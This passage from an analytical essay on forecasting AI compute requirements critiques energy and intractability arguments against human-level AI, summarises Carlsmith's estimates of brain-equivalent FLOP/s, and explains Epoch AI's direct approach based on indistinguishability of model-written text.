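Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, published a reply a week later. He says that leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and that the figure is often in single digits when models answer users (Together AI, *Research POV*, 2025). He thinks that designing software and hardware together, and training with 4-bit numbers, could bring another tenfold improvement. He adds that the models of late 2025 were trained on older chips, so nobody had yet seen what the newest clusters could produce.

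Fu shows that there is room for improvement, but it is limited. Going from 20% to full use would give at most a fivefold gain, and using fewer bits per number is the kind of gain that Dettmers says can't be repeated. When the two debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again stressed the resources needed to move data, which may be why so much arithmetic capacity goes unused.

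Even if both are right about chips, developers can go on scaling for a while by buying more chips (a later section covers how many, and how much power they would take). Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau. Developers have since released clearly stronger models, which counts against that, though his estimate of one or two more years of scaling runs to the end of 2027.

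### The energy argument

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence built from silicon chips would use more power than civilisation can supply. They are writing about a system far more capable than one person, but their estimate of the power needed to match a single brain is so high that it would rule out human-level AI as well.

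They calculate the power as a product:

E = E_brain × f × G × s

- E_brain is the power a human brain uses, which they put at 12 watts.
- f is how many times more energy chips need than a brain for the same thinking. They use 2.7 × 10¹⁴.
- G is the number of people the system has to match. They assume that 1% of humanity does the planning for everyone else and spends a tenth of its lifetime on it, which comes to 8 million full-time brains.
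- s is the margin of superiority. They use 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

This gives 7.8 × 10²² watts, about 65 billion times US generating capacity. In a more optimistic version, the system has to beat only one person and needs a thousandth of the energy per brain. That still takes 10¹³ watts, about eight times US capacity.

Almost everything depends on f, which comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in detail down to its molecules. The derivation, with the arithmetic redone, goes like this:

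1. A simulation of 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of brain activity.
2. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so at the same slow pace it would take 2.7 gigawatts.
3. Dividing by 12 watts gives a ratio of about 2.2 × 10⁸. Stiefel and Coggan have 9 × 10⁸.
4. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so running in real time takes about 29,000 times as much power. They multiply by 300,000, although they also describe the simulation as thirty thousand times slower than life.

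These corrections lower f by a factor of about forty, to about 6.5 × 10¹². The optimistic case then needs about 230 gigawatts, or a fifth of US generating capacity, which is enormous for one machine but physically possible. The main case is still infeasible, because it needs nearly 2 × 10²¹ watts, roughly 10,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

#### Why a detailed simulation is the wrong basis

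The arithmetic error matters less than the choice of starting point. The Blue Brain machine ran at about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for those eight hours. Scaling that up to a human brain in real time gives 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s, about 400 times Dettmers's figure and 400 million times Carlsmith's.

The energy limit disappears if we use Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for one brain. Frontier, the supercomputer that Stiefel and Coggan use for comparison, does 1.685 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 21 megawatts. At that efficiency, one brain's computation takes about 12.5 kilowatts, and matching 8 million brains three times over would take about 300 gigawatts, or a quarter of US capacity. So the claim that we can't supply enough energy for the chips depends on how many operations intelligence needs.

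Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine needn't reproduce the brain's exact structure, but they insist that it must do the same amount of computation, and they refuse to count "shortcuts" through clever programming. This assumes the point in dispute. Their allowance of a factor of 1,000 for a machine that skips biological detail is a guess. Dettmers, who is no optimist about AI, warned in 2015 against using brain simulations to forecast it. Nobody had shown that a brain simulation could do anything useful, such as recognise an object, so he didn't think simulations were much help in estimating the hardware needed for a system that does.

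Existing AI systems cast doubt on Stiefel and Coggan's premise, although their conclusion hasn't been disproved, since nobody has built a superintelligence. A model the size of Llama 3 405B needs about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person reads. At Frontier's efficiency, the arithmetic alone would use about 50 watts. That is a few times the power of a brain, but it would be hundreds of trillions of times if their original f were right. Stiefel and Coggan don't accept text production as evidence of human-level intelligence, and a person who reads also does much that a language model doesn't. However, that difference would have to account for nearly the whole gap between the two ratios.

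### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that learning from data cannot produce human-like AI in any practical amount of time, whatever the hardware. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out their theorem and disputes what it shows.

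The theorem concerns a problem called AI-by-Learning. An engineer can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each pairing a situation s with a behaviour b. She has to find a program A, no longer than a set limit K, that meets this condition with some non-negligible probability:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the subset that suits the situation, and n measures the size of the problem. The fraction is the program's chance of success if it picks a behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by some power of n. So the program only has to be a little more humanlike than random choice.

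The proof is a *reduction*, an argument that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives inputs paired with yes-or-no answers and a guarantee that either a short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must say which is true. If a fast learner for AI-by-Learning, given these pairs, found a program that beat chance, the answer would be "perfect". Since no fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance should exist, no such learner should exist either.

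#### Guerzhoy's objection

The weak step in the proof is the switch from human data to the Perfect-vs-Chance pairs. A learner that works on human behaviour might fail completely on those pairs, and so not help solve the hard problem. The proof works only if the learner succeeds on *any* distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy agrees that no fast method can do that, but says researchers have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute and infeasible to learn. The theorem doesn't show that human behaviour is one of these functions.

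He illustrates this by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof applies without changes, so it would imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet a convolutional network learned to do it in 2012. The same argument would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Worst-case hardness describes the hardest examples of a problem, and a particular example may be easier. Deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once is hard in general but easy if no condition has more than two parts. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure that a learning method can use. People's sentences mostly follow a grammar, and their chess moves follow the rules. Convolutional networks did well on photographs partly because their design suits the structure of images. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch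 online journal of language and literature, reported the theorem with the qualification "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but developers make such assumptions whenever they choose an architecture.

Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows strings of gibberish that no person would produce.

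A better defence might be that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms, including ones that nobody can infer from their results, such as encryption. Guerzhoy doubts people can do this in their heads. They can with pen and paper, but then the training data may include the intermediate steps, which makes learning easier. A learner can't predict messages encrypted with a key it never sees, but people without the key can't either, so human-level AI doesn't require this ability.

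Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible. Children offer some evidence that it is, because they learn to behave like the people around them in a few years, though evolution may have supplied the assumptions they start with. The theorem also describes only how the required computation grows as problems get larger, so even if the proof were repaired, we couldn't tell from it alone whether a problem of the relevant size needs 10²⁵ FLOP or 10⁶⁰.

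#### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude in a conference abstract on the MathPsych site that any AI systems made in the short run are "at best decoys", which look like human cognition without capturing it. Van Rooij and Guest repeated this claim in a 2026 article that Radboud University publicised.

If the theorem applied to real human data, programs should struggle to learn even a slight advantage over chance as situations become longer and more complicated. Writing is a large part of recorded human behaviour, and language models have predicted it far better than chance since well before 2025. DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026, accepts a million tokens of text at once. This evidence is similar to the ImageNet example, but the data are much closer to what the theorem is supposed to be about.

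It doesn't refute the charge that such systems are decoys, which is about whether they think as people do. A system could do nearly all the cognitive work people do and still be a poor model of the human mind. Cognitive scientists have good reason to care about that difference, but it doesn't affect how much compute the work takes.

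## How much computation would match a human brain

Byrnes thinks doing what the brain does takes at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, while Dettmers puts it at 10²¹ or more, at least ten million times as much. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the fullest attempt at an estimate. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. He tried four methods: counting the signals between brain cells, scaling up from parts of the brain whose work computers can already do, working from the brain's energy use, and working from how fast it moves information.

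He asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. Only inputs and outputs count, so a machine that can review a scientific paper as well and as quickly as a person meets the standard for that task. He also assumes that the machine has all the memory and communication it needs, so a real computer with that many FLOP/s might still fall short.

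His comparison with a bridge of 100,000 bricks explains why the answer is a budget that is probably sufficient, and why the minimum could be much lower. He extends it to explain why he doesn't look for the number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain. If the old bridge were steel, an engineer could work out how many bricks would do the same job. But the engineer couldn't say how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to without knowing whether equivalence means strength, weight, cost or something else. Similarly, we can ask how many floating point operations would do the brain's job without believing that the brain performs them.

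### Counting the signals between cells

A neuron takes in signals at its synapses. If the voltage across its outer membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, which means that it sends an electrical pulse, or *spike*, to its synapses with other neurons. Carlsmith reasons that whatever else happens inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends. A program that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest. His basic calculation has three steps:

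1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. Each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second.
3. Modelling the effect of each spike on the receiving neuron takes 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The firing rate is much lower than in many earlier estimates. Kurzweil, for example, allowed 200 calculations a second at every connection. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but they can't sustain that rate because spikes take a lot of energy. Lennie estimated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes a second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Recordings from living brains may give too high a rate because they tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are almost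 silent. But some of the experts Carlsmith consulted used rates of up to 10 a second, which would raise the top of the range tenfold.

At the low end, a spike takes one addition, which adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The numbers needn't be precise, because estimates of the information in a synapse's strength run from a quarter of a bit to about five bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. The high end of 100 FLOP covers an estimate by Sarpeshkar, who allows 40 FLOP to model how the current through a synapse rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The other 60 FLOP allow for whatever the simple model misses.

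#### Deciding when to fire

The brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. But a simulation has to process each synapse only when a spike arrives, once a second or less, while it may have to check every neuron a thousand times a second. These two factors roughly cancel, so computing whether neurons fire could take a substantial share of the total computation, depending on how complicated a model each neuron needs.

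| Model of a neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's spiking neuron | 13 | 1 ms | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for one compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 10⁷ | 1 ms | 10²¹ |

The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith thinks they include more detail than a program would need to do the brain's tasks, so he uses them for his high-end estimate. He suspects that most computational neuroscientists with an opinion would agree that the detail is unnecessary. Simpler models have predicted the spikes of real neurons fairly well. In one comparison, they matched 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, a common type in the cortex. But those cells were in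 a dish, and the researchers injected current directly into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites.

#### Learning

Learning changes how strongly neurons affect one another, and a machine that matches a brain must be able to learn new tasks. Carlsmith calls the cost of learning one of his largest uncertainties. He budgets up to another 100 FLOP for each spike at a synapse, on the following evidence:

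- In the classic models, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the neurons on either side, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP.
- If the brain uses something like gradient descent, learning would roughly double the cost of running the network. (By the count of Kaplan and colleagues it would triple it.)
- Many changes are slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of the small spines on dendrites, where many synapses form, appeared or vanished over two weeks.
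- By Lennie's figures, ordinary signalling accounts for more than half the energy the cortex uses, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else.

These estimates are not based on knowledge of how the brain learns, and people learn in ways that nobody can reproduce in a machine. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists consulted, suggested that the brain may adjust its ion channels (the pores that let current into a cell) as well as its synapses. If he is right, the estimates would have to be higher, because there are many more ion channels than synapses.

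The combined range for the three parts is still about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Adding them would triple both ends, but Carlsmith thinks that would suggest more precision than the numbers have. He lists nine earlier estimates, from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷, that also multiply synapses by firing rates. Their similarity to his range is weak support, because all of the estimates would be wrong if the general approach is wrong.

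### How complicated is one neuron?

The best evidence for a much higher figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained artificial networks to predict the output of one cortical neuron. Their target was a detailed computer model of the neuron, to which they fed random inputs. They got accurate predictions, to the millisecond, from a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. Carlsmith works out what it would take to run one such network for every neuron in the brain:

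1. The first layer does about 5.7 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every millisecond of activity. The other six layers do about 3.4 million, for a total of about 9 million.
2. Each of these pairs counts as 2 FLOP, and there are 1,000 milliseconds in a second, so one neuron takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
3. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, close to the figure Dettmers reached by another route.

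Almost all of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, which responds to some of the signals arriving at synapses. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed its effects from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

The result is a reason to take dendrites seriously, but it may overstate how much computation the brain needs. Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, because a better search might find a smaller one that works. They also tried to predict every spike and the voltage between spikes, and much of that precision is unnecessary if the brain mostly uses average firing rates, as Carlsmith guesses it does in many contexts. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues found that a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in the output of another detailed neuron model, while a one-layer network explained 82%. The two groups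 predicted different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the computation needed depends heavily on how exact the match must be.

Even the smallest network that could predict a neuron might do much more computation than the neuron usefully performs. Forecasters may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, for example, even though the hurricane couldn't be used to run the supercomputer's programs. To avoid this problem, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a living cortical neuron a task that their network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do far more computation than the simple models imply. Paul Christiano, who advised both Carlsmith and Cotra, was very sceptical that it would work.

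#### The tree argument

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of Anthropic, suggested why dendrites might add little to the computation required. They branch like a tree, so each input travels along one path to the cell body. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and each non-linear step, such as applying a threshold, takes 10.

- A neuron without dendrites adds its inputs and applies one non-linear step, for 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP.
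- A neuron with ten branches handles 100 inputs on each branch, for 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 FLOP. The cell body then combines the ten results for another 10 + 10, which makes 1,120 in total.

The branches let the neuron do more interesting things with 11% more computation. A tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so computation rises by a factor of about 11 at most.

This is a good argument against any estimate that multiplies synapses by branches, as Dettmers's does. It is a weaker defense of Carlsmith's own range, as he admits, because he counts a synapse only when a spike arrives. If a program had to update 100 or 1,000 branches in every neuron each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, the computation required could rise by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

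#### Time steps

The compute a simulation needs also depends on when it updates its synapses. Updating all 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them every millisecond takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Shorter time steps would take more. Cells in the part of an owl's brain that locates sounds respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, but this doesn't establish whether the brain needs such precision in general. Engineers can also often avoid the extra computation. One large simulation in 2009 updated its neurons at every step but its synapses only when spikes arrived.

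### Other cells and signals

Neurons also communicate in ways that the basic calculation leaves out. Carlsmith doesn't deny that these affect behaviour, but he doubts they would add much to an estimate that already covers synapses and learning.

Glia are brain cells other than neurons. Neuroscientists long believed there were ten for every neuron, but now put the ratio at about one to one. Some glia can detect activity at a single synapse, and in zebrafish they help the animal change its behaviour when its current actions aren't working. If each glial cell took as much computation as a neuron, the total would about double, a small change given how wide the range of estimates is. They probably take less, since by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

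Neurons also release larger molecules called neuropeptides, which drift between cells and affect groups of them. This signalling is slow and rare, and a nerve ending may take about 400 spikes to release a single packet. A neuron's electric field can also shift its neighbours' voltage, but by less than half a millivolt, while a resting neuron needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to fire.

Direct electrical connections between neurons are harder to dismiss. They pass signals continuously, so a program might have to update them every millisecond. A chemical synapse needs an update only about once a second, so the electrical connections would have to be about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses to require less computation overall. They are rarer, but Carlsmith doesn't give a count. He discounts them mainly because neuroscientists seem to treat them as minor, though he suspects this consensus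 could partly reflect outdated assumptions or limits on what neuroscientists can measure.

### Why the count might be far too high

Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to make up for this by using many of them to represent the same thing. In recordings from small regions of the brain, about ten variables can describe most of the joint activity of thousands of neurons. A digital computer has almost no noise to average out, so a program might track the ten variables instead of simulating every neuron. Carlsmith says investigating this possibility would have been his first priority for further work.

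He also applies his method to Nvidia's V100 chip, whose speed he knows. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand how it works might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. This is the same mistake as simulating a pocket calculator's transistors to multiply two numbers, and nobody knows how large it is for a brain. The brain's true requirement could still be high, because someone who counts components without understanding them could also miss something essential.

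The brain may also have parts that a given task doesn't need. The cerebellum holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons but makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass. A few people born without one have only mild intellectual impairment, though others without one have serious problems with movement and thinking. Leaving out the cerebellum would change the estimate by less than a factor of ten.

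Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower figure stronger than those for a higher one. The V100 comparison supports his view, because it shows how an estimate based on counting components can be wrong by several orders of magnitude even if every number used is correct.

### What simulated nervous systems show

A simulation that behaved like a real animal would help settle which details matter, because researchers could then simplify it until it stopped working. The obvious candidate is the worm *C. elegans*, because it has only 302 neurons and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But in 2020, Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the behaviour of its nervous system.

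Lack of computing power can't explain this failure. If each neuron took as much computation as Beniaguev's deep network, the worm's 302 neurons would need about 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than a tenth of what one RTX 4090 graphics card can do. Researchers instead lacked measurements of how the worm's cells behave. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how many FLOP/s a brain needs, but it means that nobody had confirmed, even for a very simple animal, that any particular level of detail is enough.

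Better measurements might not be enough either. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a simple microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of it, but the methods still didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

Researchers have had some success modeling simpler circuits. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that move its muscles, and researchers have reproduced those rhythms with Hodgkin–Huxley models. Very different settings for the neurons and synapses give nearly the same rhythm, so a program needn't copy each setting exactly. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, pointed out that most models can't reproduce its smooth changes from one mode of operation to another. Testing only the steady rhythm would not reveal this failure.

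Estimates of the computation needed to simulate a whole human brain vary widely with the level of detail. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one of the behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on copying brains into computers, most participants seemed to think that the necessary level of detail would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. These figures are for reproducing a brain, which may take much more computation than performing the same tasks.

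### Scaling up from tasks computers can do

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a program can do. Researchers measure how much computation the program uses and scale that figure up to the whole brain. This avoids decisions about biological detail.

Moravec estimated from the retina that matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He allowed for the retina's detection of edges and movement, but it also anticipates where a moving object is going, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to huge changes in brightness. Researchers have since trained deep networks to predict the spikes the retina sends to the brain. Carlsmith estimates that a network trained on salamander cells takes about 10⁷ FLOP/s for each of the retina's output cells, and one trained on primate cells about 10⁸. With a million output cells, the whole retina would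 need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The brain is a thousand to a million times larger, depending on whether one compares neurons, volume, energy or synapses, so it would need 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

These figures are less reliable than they look. The 10⁷ figure holds only if 2,500 cells share one network. With the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, the computation per cell is about 200 times higher. The networks may also use more computation than they need. The salamander network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 points. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier whose task is probably at least as hard as that of a small patch of retina, sorts ten larger colour images a second into 1,000 categories with half as much computation.

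#### From image recognition to the whole brain

Carlsmith uses the same classifier for an estimate based on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. His middle estimate goes as follows:

1. The classifier needs 10⁹ FLOP for an image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the matching rate is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
2. People are better at recognising things than the classifier is. He supposes that matching them would take 100 times as much computation, or 10¹² FLOP/s.
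3. The visual cortex holds 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. He supposes that it devotes 1% of its capacity to this kind of task, which is 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain.
4. Dividing 10¹² by 0.1% gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and dividing by 0.01% gives 10¹⁶.

His other assumptions give results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He calls his choices for the second and third steps "very made-up". In a study of 307 neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex, the image accounted for more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons. In mice, activity in the same area also varies with the animal's movements. If neuroscientists don't know what most of this tissue does, they can't say what share of it recognises objects.

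The result fits the range from counting signals, but it depends on two unconstrained guesses that could have put it almost anywhere. Carlsmith notes that an estimate well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain would require assuming that the classifier does only about a thousandth of the computation needed to match 1% of the first visual area. He takes this as weak evidence that his range isn't far too low.

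### The limit set by energy

Landauer's principle in physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

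An ordinary FLOP erases bits because the chip discards the inputs, which can't be recovered from the output. A sum of 12, for example, could come from 5 and 7 or from 4 and 8. If each FLOP erased just one bit, a perfectly efficient computer running on the brain's power could do 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith lowers this to about 10²¹ for 8-bit numbers, and to about 10¹⁹ for the kind of multiplying circuits used in 2020 chips.

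None of these is a strict upper limit on what it would take to match the brain, because the brain may not compute with anything like FLOP. In theory, a machine can carry out any calculation while erasing very few bits, if it keeps its intermediate results and later undoes its steps. Some physical processes also do useful work with far fewer resources than a digital chip needs to imitate them. For example, two electric currents add together when they meet in a wire, while a chip needs a circuit of many transistors to add two numbers.

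Still, several experts were confident that the requirement lies far below the limit, and some evidence supports them. In 1998, Laughlin and colleagues estimated from work on the blowfly retina that cells and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy for the information they handle. If the same is true of the human brain, 20 watts is enough to handle only about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits a second. Carlsmith thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the energy limit, partly because his other methods give lower numbers.

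### Moving information

Large computers often spend more time waiting for data than doing arithmetic, and the brain may have a similar problem. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) therefore compares the two by how fast they move information internally. It reports an estimate in *traversed edges per second* (TEPS) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI. A computer's TEPS is measured with a standard test in which it searches a graph, a set of points joined by lines called edges, and the score is the number of edges it follows each second. The brain's neurons also form a graph, so its TEPS can be estimated by counting each spike that crosses a synapse as following one edge.

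By this estimate, the brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and neurons fire 0.1 to 2 times a second. Multiplying these gives 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The record holder in 2015, the Sequoia supercomputer, reached 2.3 × 10¹³, so the brain was between about equally fast and 30 times as fast. Grace calculated that this much communication would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. If the price fell tenfold every four years, which she called a "fairly wild guess", it would reach $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029.

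AI Impacts also found that eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. At the same ratio, the brain would come to 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This estimate overlaps with the count of signals, because both start by multiplying synapses by firing rates. They differ mainly in how many FLOP they allow for each spike. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100, based on what a synapse does, while the TEPS estimate allows about 550, which reflects how engineers chose to build supercomputers.

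A different comparison would suggest a lower figure, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. According to Carlsmith, Christiano loosely estimated that the brain moves information no faster than a V100 does. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate.

### The estimate and how far to trust it

Carlsmith thinks it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. His subjective probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required is under 10%.

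Carlsmith also stresses that experts have reached no consensus. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that the brain needs anything more, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that a program can leave any of it out. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, so each expert's answer depends largely on where they start. Carlsmith warns that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards low estimates.

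The energy limit and the count of signals are the most useful evidence here. The energy limit makes figures far above 10²¹ hard to believe. The count of signals shows that getting from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ requires assuming either that simulating a neuron takes something close to Beniaguev's network or that a program must update far more parts of the brain far more often, neither of which is absurd. A forecast that uses 10¹⁵ should still allow for an error of at least a factor of 100 in either direction, with more room for error on the low side.

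### Compared with current chips and models

At peak speed, one of Nvidia's 2023 H800 chips matches the central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's main range therefore corresponds to between 0.01 and 100 chips. A requirement of 10²¹ FLOP/s would take a million chips, ten times as many as in the 100,000-chip clusters of late 2025. If chips run at only a quarter of their peak speed, the number needed in each case is four times as high.

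Memory could matter more than arithmetic. Eugene Izhikevich's simulation on the scale of the human brain would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step. Holding that much data would take more than 400,000 RTX 4090 cards, though a program that did the brain's work in some other way might need far less memory.

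Current language models use much less computation than any of these estimates for the brain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, needs about 10¹¹ FLOP for each token, or 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s at human reading speed, not counting the extra computation for long inputs. That is a twentieth of the bottom of Carlsmith's range and a two-thousandth of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A model working through a problem at 100 tokens a second would use about 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of the range.

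Part of the gap exists because a brain also sees, moves a body and keeps learning. The brain may also use far more computation than its cognitive work requires, or the models may still be too small to do all that cognitive work. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but it shows that developers could run much larger models on existing hardware if they could train them. At reading speed, the model Cotra imagined would use 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 20,000 times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

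## What existing AI systems show about the training requirement

The brain is the only system known to have human abilities, and estimates of how much it computes differ by many orders of magnitude. Trained AI models are easier to measure, and Epoch AI's database lists more than 3,700 of them. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) therefore estimate the training requirement from how models improve as developers scale them up, a method Barnett calls the *direct approach*. They object that biological anchors give forecasts only for human-level AI, with no earlier milestones to check against existing systems.

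### From prediction error to convincing text

Language models learn to imitate human writing by predicting it. Suppose a model could write scientific papers that an expert couldn't tell from the work of good scientists. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that it would be at least as competent as the scientists, since the expert would notice any weakness. They illustrate this with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program from a human grandmaster, and nearly all games end sooner, the program probably plays at least about as well as a grandmaster.

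The method works out how much text a judge has to read before spotting the model. Here is the calculation for Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model of 2022, with the constants from the interactive version that Epoch AI published:

1. The Chinchilla scaling law includes a floor, E, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Only the other two terms, for limited parameters and limited data, measure faulty imitation. For Chinchilla they come to about 0.06 + 0.16, or 0.23 before rounding.
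2. An ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely the model and a human are to write any given text, gains 0.23 units of evidence from an average token. The units are natural logarithms of the odds, so each token multiplies the odds on the right answer by about 1.25.
3. Going from even odds to 90% confidence, or nine to one, takes ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units. The judge ends up confident of the wrong answer one time in ten, so the average net movement is 0.8 × 2.2 ≈ 1.76 units. Dividing by 0.23 gives about 8 tokens.
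4. Human judges miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that people need some constant multiple of the ideal judge's text, which they call the *slowdown*. Epoch AI's median guess is 53, so a person would need about 400 tokens of Chinchilla's writing, or 300 words.

In one line, the length k that a model can sustain before a judge with slowdown s identifies it is:

k ≈ 1.76 × s ÷ (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)

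Forecasters get a compute requirement by choosing the length of text they think matters and working backwards. Epoch AI started from the typical scientific paper, at about 5,600 tokens, and settled on an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000. The middle of that range on a log scale is about 21,000 tokens. To keep up the imitation for that long, a model would need to reduce the 0.23 to about 0.004. With the best split between parameters and data, this takes about 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

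Barnett reached a similar figure in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. He thought training a model to pass as human in text longer than an average scientific paper would probably take less than about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He allowed for scientific writing being harder to learn than the internet text used to fit the scaling law, suggesting a factor of 100 as an example.

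### How much the guesses matter

The slowdown and the length of text both come from polls of Epoch AI's own staff, and the answer is very sensitive to both. With these constants, the required compute grows as roughly the 6.5th power of k/s, so doubling the length of text multiplies the compute by about 90. If one 5,600-token paper is long enough, the requirement falls from 5 × 10³⁴ to about 10³¹ FLOP.

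The assumption about the judge affects the compute estimate just as much. Epoch AI's 15th and 85th percentiles for the slowdown are about 10 and 290, and the resulting compute estimates differ by a factor of about four billion. Together, the two guesses give an 80% range of about 18 orders of magnitude, before any adjustment for the training runs that developers have already tried. The direct approach is therefore hardly more precise than Cotra's anchors, which Barnett and Besiroglu criticised for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude.

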